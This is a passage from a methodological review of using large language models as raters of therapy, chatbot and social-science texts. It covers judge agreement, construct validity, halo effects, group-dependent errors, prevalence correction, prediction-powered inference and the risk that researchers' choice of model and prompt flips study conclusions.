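*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that tells a model to refuse dangerous requests supportively, with a self-help step and a referral to professional help. Qwen 3.5 397B scored the replies for refusal, psychological grounding, referral to outside resources and relevance. The team chose this judge from three candidates because it agreed best with two human annotators, a PhD student in psychology and a student of business informatics, on 50 replies. Its kappas with them were 0.57 and 0.61. These are probably slightly too high, because the team used the same 50 replies to choose the judge and to measure its agreement.

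The judge's rank correlation with each annotator was at least 0.90, much higher than the kappas. A judge that was consistently lenient, consistently severe or often off by one point would produce such a gap. Barmina and colleagues use the agreement to support comparisons between prompts and don't claim that the judge is as reliable as a person.

On 500 requests, the new prompt raised the judge's average score from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100. If the judge were equally lenient towards both sets of replies, this would have little effect on the increase. But if it were especially lenient towards replies that contain a helpline number and a warm closing sentence, this would inflate the increase. The 50 human-rated replies include 25 from each prompt, so the researchers can compare the judge's average error on the two sets, although so small a sample would reveal only a large difference in leniency.

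## Evidence that the scores measure the construct

An LLM's scores may agree with those of a trained human panel because both reflect the same quality in a conversation, or because both reflect the same surface cue, such as long replies or warm wording. If the model's and the panel's empathy scores each correlate at 0.7 with the length of the counsellor's replies, and have nothing else in common, they will still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which many studies would report as moderate agreement. Pita describes a real case of a shared mistake, in which the model and the human raters misread negative phrasing in the same way when rating speed dates.

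The usual test is still to compare the model's ratings with an accepted set of labels. *Validating LLMs in social science* counts 22 papers that did this, for 39 rating tasks. In some, the human-labelled sample was tiny, such as 50 of 68,000 posts. Twelve papers compared the model with another program, such as a word-counting tool, which may respond to the same surface cues as the model.

Psychologists look for several other kinds of evidence when they test a questionnaire, and all of them apply to an LLM rater. The table uses counsellors' empathy as the construct.

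| Kind of evidence | What to check | A result that would cast doubt on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the definition | Whether the prompt asks about understanding as well as kindness | Every item is about warm wording |
| Relation to other measures | Whether scores rise with clients' reports of feeling understood | No correlation |
| Separation from other constructs | Whether scores follow other empathy measures more closely than they follow politeness | A stronger correlation with politeness |
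| Prediction of outcomes | Whether clients of high-scoring counsellors stay in therapy longer | No difference in dropout |
| Equal accuracy across groups | Whether errors are alike for native and non-native speakers | Fluent counsellors score too high |

When scores don't relate to another measure as expected, there is usually more than one possible explanation. Simons and colleagues scored the strength of people's attitudes with prompts that looked sensible and gave reliable results. The scores were related to how people expressed support, as expected, but not to how they expressed opposition. The prompts may have measured positive evaluation instead of attitude strength, or strong attitudes may lead people to argue for things more than against them. The measure used for comparison can also be the wrong standard. In the empathy study, for example, even experts' ratings hardly agreed with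 those of the people who had asked for support.

### Eight questions about engagement in therapy

*Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest attempts to collect such evidence for therapy conversations. The team aimed to measure how engaged patients were in psychotherapy, using 1,131 sessions with 155 patients at a German outpatient clinic. Software transcribed the recordings, with a word error rate of about 27% compared with manual transcripts. The team then divided the transcripts into 4,574 segments, about four per session.

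ChatGPT drafted 120 items based on a published theory of engagement, which covers motivation, the relationship with the therapist, and effort during and between sessions. A typical item is a rating from 0 to 100 of how motivated the patient is to complete their homework. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rated each segment on each item in a separate call and returned only a number. It ran on the clinic's servers so that no transcript left them.

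A program reduced the 120 items to eight. It dropped items with badly distributed scores and items that correlated weakly with the rest, then ranked the remaining items by their correlations with all the validation measures and kept the top eight. Those measures included the patients' symptoms after session 25, so the choice of items used the outcome that the scale was later shown to predict.

The eight-item scale had an omega of 0.953. Omega measures internal consistency, like Cronbach's alpha, but allows some items to reflect the common factor more strongly than others. The team also tested whether a single factor could explain how the items varied together. Three of the four fit indices were good, but the fourth, RMSEA, was 0.108, and values above 0.08 count as poor. Eberhardt and colleagues point out that RMSEA exaggerates misfit in models with few degrees of freedom. This may partly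 explain the result, although a one-factor model of eight items has 20 degrees of freedom, which isn't especially few. Another likely cause is that three of the items are about homework and probably share something that the other five don't.

The researchers used cross-validation to find out how much the selection had inflated the results. They repeatedly chose items on two thirds of the patients and tested the resulting scale on the remaining third. Omega hardly changed (0.947), while RMSEA rose to 0.135. The table gives correlations from the full sample, where selection and testing used the same patients, and regression coefficients from the held-out patients. The two columns are on different scales, so only their signs are comparable.

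| Measure | Reported by | Correlation, full sample | Coefficient, held-out patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Patient | 0.413 | 0.174 (0.059 to 0.289) |
| Alliance | Patient | 0.376 | 0.167 (0.007 to 0.326) |
| Alliance | Therapist | 0.406 | 0.193 (0.042 to 0.344) |
| Coping with problems | Patient | 0.337 | 0.305 (0.055 to 0.555) |
| Effort between sessions | Therapist | 0.390 | 0.278 (0.065 to 0.490) |
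| Symptoms after session 25 | Patient | −0.304 | −0.177 (−0.344 to −0.009) |

All six relationships held in patients whose data were not used to choose the items, although the intervals for symptoms and patient-rated alliance barely exclude zero. This is evidence that a small model can extract something clinically relevant from imperfect transcripts. The correlation with later symptoms was −0.304, so the scale accounts for about 9% of their variation. The researchers describe no adjustment for how ill the patients were at intake, so the scores may partly reflect that patients with milder problems find it easier to do their homework.

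The evidence that the scale measures engagement is weaker. Seven of the eight items are about homework, exercises or putting therapy into practice, and none concerns the relationship with the therapist, so the scale covers much less of the theory than the original 120 items did. If it measured practice between sessions, it should correlate most with the therapists' ratings of that practice, but it correlated about as strongly with alliance and motivation. The selection rule may have caused this, because it favoured items that were related to everything at once. Another possible cause is that the therapists rated effort with a single question, since a noisy measure tends to have weaker correlations. Comparing the scale with a measure of something that should be unrelated to engagement, such as how talkative the patient is, would have helped to show what the scale measures.

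The model also had to rate the homework item for segments in which nobody mentioned homework. With about four segments per session, this must have happened often. Patients' average scores had a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of only 7 on the 100-point scale, which would fit a mixture of informative segments and many that received noncommittal ratings. Eberhardt and colleagues suggest adding a "not evaluable" option.

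### One impression, repeated eight times

An omega of 0.953 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scale can reach a value that high without measuring its construct. The Spearman-Brown formula gives standardised alpha when the average correlation between items replaces the reliability of a single rating. With eight items, an average correlation of 0.71 is enough for an alpha of 0.95. If Llama's ratings all reflect one general impression of how good a patient someone is, and that impression accounts for 71% of the variance in each item, alpha will reach 0.95 whether or not the impression is accurate. The selection also removed any item that correlated at less than 0.70 with the total, so a high value was almost guaranteed.

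When one model answers eight similar questions about the same segment, a misreading can affect all eight answers, even in separate calls. The errors may therefore not cancel out as they partly do when eight people each answer one question about a patient.

*LLM Judges as Raters* measured this halo effect in essay scores as how much a judge's marks for different qualities moved together after controlling for the essay's overall quality. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved the effect but didn't remove it. The paper also found no credible evidence that the effect was larger in LLM judges than in trained human raters, so it isn't specific to language models. A researcher can test for it by having one model rate half the items and a different model rate the other half. If items correlate at 0.7 within each model but at 0.3 between models, much of the apparent consistency comes from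 the rater.

### Conversations compared with questionnaires

Matšenas and colleagues compared the scores from their personality prompt, shown earlier, with scores from a standard 50-item questionnaire that has ten items for each trait. The 33 participants filled in the questionnaire after their conversations with the model. The table gives the correlations between the two sets of scores, with approximate intervals calculated from the sample size.

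| Trait | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.58 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Openness | 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.44 | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.42 | 0.09 to 0.67 |
| Agreeableness | 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

All five are moderate and, with so few people, imprecise. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the traits could easily be due to chance. Average scores differed significantly between the methods for agreeableness and extraversion. The researchers call the other three traits "statistically equivalent", but failing to find a difference among 33 people doesn't establish that there is none, as they partly acknowledge in their limitations.

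Conscientiousness also failed a test of whether the scores distinguish one trait from another. When the researchers grouped the ten sets of scores by similarity, conscientiousness from the conversations was grouped with extraversion instead of with conscientiousness from the questionnaire. Perhaps models rate people as organised when they talk readily about getting things done. The grouping is exploratory, but an employer using such scores to find careful applicants could end up selecting outgoing ones.

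Participants rated the two profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence of validity, because people will accept quite different descriptions of themselves as accurate. They do suggest users wouldn't notice when the scores were wrong.

Correlations can be much lower even when scores are almost perfectly repeatable. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) used written submissions to the European Commission's consultation on its planned AI law. For 348 submissions, the same organisation or person had also answered survey questions about their concerns on a scale from 0 to 5. Qwen3.5 rated the texts for the same concerns in five separate runs, and the ICC across runs was above 0.99.

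In Batzdorfer and Santagiustina's study, the model's scores correlated with the survey answers at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The model rated how prominent a concern was in the text, while respondents reported how strongly they felt it. A company may worry a great deal about safety but write mostly about paperwork. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina therefore treat the scores as a possible measure of what organisations choose to emphasise in public, but not as a substitute for the survey. The same distinction applies to chatbot dialogue, where a user may be lonely without ever mentioning it.

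### Changing the cue and keeping the construct

Correlations can't easily separate a construct from a cue that usually accompanies it. Empathic replies are often longer and warmer, so even an accurate rater's scores will correlate with length. An experiment can separate the two by editing a reply to change only one of them. In this invented example, a client says, "My mother died in March. I still can't open her letters." Empathy here means that the counsellor communicates an understanding of what the client feels.

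| Version | Counsellor's reply | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Reading them might make her death feel final. | |
| Longer, same understanding | Reading them, I mean the letters you mentioned just now, might make her death back in March feel final. | None |
| Warmer, understanding removed | Oh, I'm so sorry! Sending you lots of love. Letters are such a lovely thing to keep. | Lower |

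A model is responding to length if it raises the second score, and to warm words if it raises the third. A full test needs many such pairs, and people who don't know its purpose should check that the edits changed only what was intended.

Researchers have used this method to expose shortcuts before. Pita describes an experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share most of their words, one usually does follow from the other, so the team wrote cases where it doesn't, such as pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. The models' accuracy on these cases fell below 10%, while guessing would have given 50% and people scored 97%. The models were much older and smaller than current ones, but ordinary test sentences would not have revealed the problem in any model.

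*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) changed only the names and pronouns in fixed descriptions of people. Gender had no significant effect on the ratings of how socially attractive these people were. The study sensibly limits this conclusion to names and pronouns, because a model could still treat men and women differently based on how they talk. The descriptions were also written profiles, not dialogue.

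### Errors that differ between groups

A rater that makes few errors overall can still distort a comparison if the errors fall mostly on one group. Pita reports that Ashwin and colleagues had four models code 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts in Bangladesh. For ten of 19 codes, the errors depended on who was speaking. On low educational ambition, the errors were 48% more negative for refugees than for hosts, and 49% more positive for parents of sons than for parents of daughters. Errors that large could create a false difference between groups or reverse a real one. A classifier trained on the same human codes had biased errors for only one of the 19, so it was possible to assign most of the codes without this bias.

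*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* has more reassuring results for GPT-4o. It compared four methods of detecting trust, anxiety, numeracy and health literacy in what people wrote about healthcare. It measured fairness by dividing the share of one group's texts that got a positive label by the share for another group. With GPT-4o, the ratio between nonwhite and white writers was 0.96 to 1.02 for three constructs, but 0.71 for numeracy. On average, GPT-4o's ratios were closer to 1 than those of the older methods, for both race and sex.

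A model can label equal shares of two groups positive and still be less accurate for one of them. Suppose that 20 of 100 writers in each group are anxious and the model flags 20 in each, but 18 of the flags are right in the first group and only eight in the second. The ratio is 1, yet the model misses 12 of the 20 anxious writers in the second group. A ratio below 1, such as the 0.71 for numeracy, could reflect biased ratings or a real difference in what people wrote. Researchers therefore need to compare sensitivity and false-alarm rates between groups, which requires enough human labels in every group.

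Tests by dialect or language seem to be even rarer, and a search found none that held a conversation's content fixed. *LLM Judges as Raters* covers Portuguese and English, but with different essays and rubrics, so it can't isolate the effect of language. Human labels may not help much in detecting bias either, since human raters can share a prejudice against a dialect. A better test would compare scores for the same conversation in two dialects, after native speakers had checked that the meaning was unchanged.

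### When 1.09% means 0.1%

Even a rater whose errors fall equally on everyone can greatly exaggerate how common a rare behaviour is. Suppose that the behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations, which is the order of magnitude of some of Sharma and colleagues' disempowerment rates. The rater finds 90% of the real cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of the other conversations (its specificity). In 100,000 conversations:

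| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour present** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Behaviour absent** | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The rater flags 1,089 conversations, an observed rate of 1.09%, which is almost 11 times the true rate. Only 90 of the flagged conversations (8%) are real cases, even though the rater classifies about 99% of all conversations correctly. For half of the flagged conversations to be real cases, its specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

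The relation between the true rate $\theta$ and the observed rate $p$ depends only on the sensitivity $q_1$ and the specificity $q_0$. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged conversations consist of real cases that the rater found and other conversations that it wrongly flagged:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s, the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

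$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1 - (1-\hat q_0)}$$

The term $1-\hat q_0$ is the estimated rate of false alarms. Here the formula gives (0.01089 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 0.00089/0.89 = 0.001, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also shows when the raw figure is too high and when it is too low. With these error rates, it is too high when the true rate is below 9.1% and too low when the true rate is above that. For a construct present in 40% of conversations, the raw figure would be 36.6%.

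The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a sample that people have labelled. For a rare behaviour, specificity matters most:

| Estimated specificity (true value 99%) | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | −0.46%, which is impossible |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

Estimating sensitivity at 80% instead of 90% would raise the estimated rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to label about 50,000 conversations that lack the behaviour to reduce the standard error to 0.05 percentage points, which is still half the estimated rate.

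Having people read all 1,089 flagged conversations, as Moore and colleagues did with messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, takes far less work than having them read all 100,000. Accurate readers would confirm 90 cases, which puts the rate at at least 0.09%. They would not see the ten missed cases, which are among the 98,911 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 of those would most likely contain none of the ten.

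Error rates from one setting may also be wrong in another. Suppose a judge detects 90% of the flattering replies from each of two chatbots, but wrongly flags 5% of chatbot A's other replies and 15% of chatbot B's, because B has a warmer style. If A actually flatters in 20% of its replies and B in 15%, the judge will flag 22% of A's replies and 26% of B's. Correcting both figures with A's error rates gives 20% and 25%, so B still looks more flattering than A. Using B's own error rates for B gives the correct 15%.

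*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same kind of reversal in judgements of exam answers. The correction divides by a measure of the judge's quality, its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is 0 for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, this measure was 0.38 when Mistral Large judged one model's answers and 0.09 when it judged another's. Dividing by a number near zero magnifies every error, and one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating the measure separately for each thing being compared before trusting any correction.

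### A random sample of human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the conversations, and the researchers use the model's average error in that sample to correct its average over the whole collection. In the version that Fiedler gives,

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

$\bar Y$ is the rate that people found in the sample, and the two $\hat p$ values are the model's rates in the remaining conversations and in the sample. The researcher chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When $\lambda = 0$, the estimate doesn't use the model's rates.

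Suppose a model marks 30% of a large set of counselling sessions as dismissive. In a random sample of 200 further sessions, people mark 22% and the model marks 31%. With $\lambda$ = 1, the estimated share of dismissive sessions is 0.22 + (0.30 − 0.31) = 0.21. How much the model adds depends on how well it agrees with people. If its labels correlate with theirs at 0.6, the best $\lambda$ reduces the variance by 36%, so 200 human labels give about the same precision as 310 would without the model. With that correlation, a few hundred human labels can't match the precision of thousands, however many sessions the model rates.

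Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to questions such as whether trained counsellors are less dismissive. It gives every session a corrected value, which the researcher then uses in an ordinary regression. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, write the standard version as

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

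$\hat g_i$ is a prediction of the human label from the model's score and other facts about the session. $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled session $i$ and 0 if not, $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing that session for labelling, and $Y_i$ is the human label. If people label 2% of the sessions at random, each labelled session represents 50 sessions. A session with a prediction of 1 and a human label of 0 then gets a value of 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. This value makes no sense as a score for one session, but averaging such values over the whole collection cancels the model's average error. The method requires known selection probabilities, so it doesn't work with a sample of whichever sessions were easiest to label.

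The method also treats the human labels as correct, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced it, lists as a limitation. Chew and Williams relax this requirement for projects where two coders label a sample and an expert decides the final labels for a random part of it. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone. The corrected result still estimates how the expert would have labeled every conversation. Its confidence interval is valid for that estimate but doesn't account for the expert's own mistakes, such as mistaking warmth for empathy.

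For scores on a scale, a simpler remedy is calibration, which adjusts the model's scores to match those that people gave to a small set of texts. The 12 judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* differed in average severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point essay scale, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. In the worst case, 56% of essays wrongly fell below a pass mark, and calibration reduced this to 10%. It removed the constant offset from the human scores but not the disagreements about individual essays. The paper suggests using 30 to 100 human-scored essays for calibration.

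### Same texts, different findings

A study's conclusion can also depend on which model and prompt the researchers chose. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "LLM hacking", after "p-hacking", where researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. The term covers accidental cases as well as deliberate ones.

The team collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets. The texts included political manifestos, tweets and news, but no therapy or chatbot conversations. Eighteen models labelled them, using at least five prompts per task. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

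GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show and reversed the direction of another 4%. Baumann and colleagues gave equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference, and put the overall risk of a wrong conclusion at 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for the smallest models. Random labels would carry a 53% risk.

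Researchers who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. At least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, and at least one reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. With only the seven best models, false positives were still possible for 70% of the hypotheses without a real difference. High agreement with the human labels did not rule out errors either, as some combinations had an F1 of 0.93 on one task but a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion.

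"Wrong" here means a different verdict on statistical significance from the one the human labels gave, so these figures don't mean that a third of published findings are wrong. A tiny change in the data can move a result across the significance threshold, and a second set of human labels would have changed some verdicts too. The risk was highest for borderline results, at around 70%, but it didn't disappear for clear ones. GPT-4o is well behind current models, and stronger models did better in the study, although the gains shrank as the models grew. A similar problem appeared in dialogue, where only one of the classroom study's four best combinations of model and prompt reproduced both effects of the coaching.

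Mixing human and model labels without statistical correction gave false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning and a related correction method reduced this sharply, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower than with any of the combined methods. That comparison somewhat favours the human labels, because they made up at least a tenth of each dataset and so were part of the data used to determine the correct answers. Adding labels from a strong model helped when people could label only a few texts.

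Researchers can make LLM hacking harder by choosing and publishing the model, prompt and cut-off before they look at the comparison of interest. They can also repeat the analysis with several other reasonable models and prompts and report every result. If trained counsellors score as more empathic in 19 of 20 versions, the choice of rater probably didn't create the difference, although all 20 versions could still be giving higher scores to longer replies.
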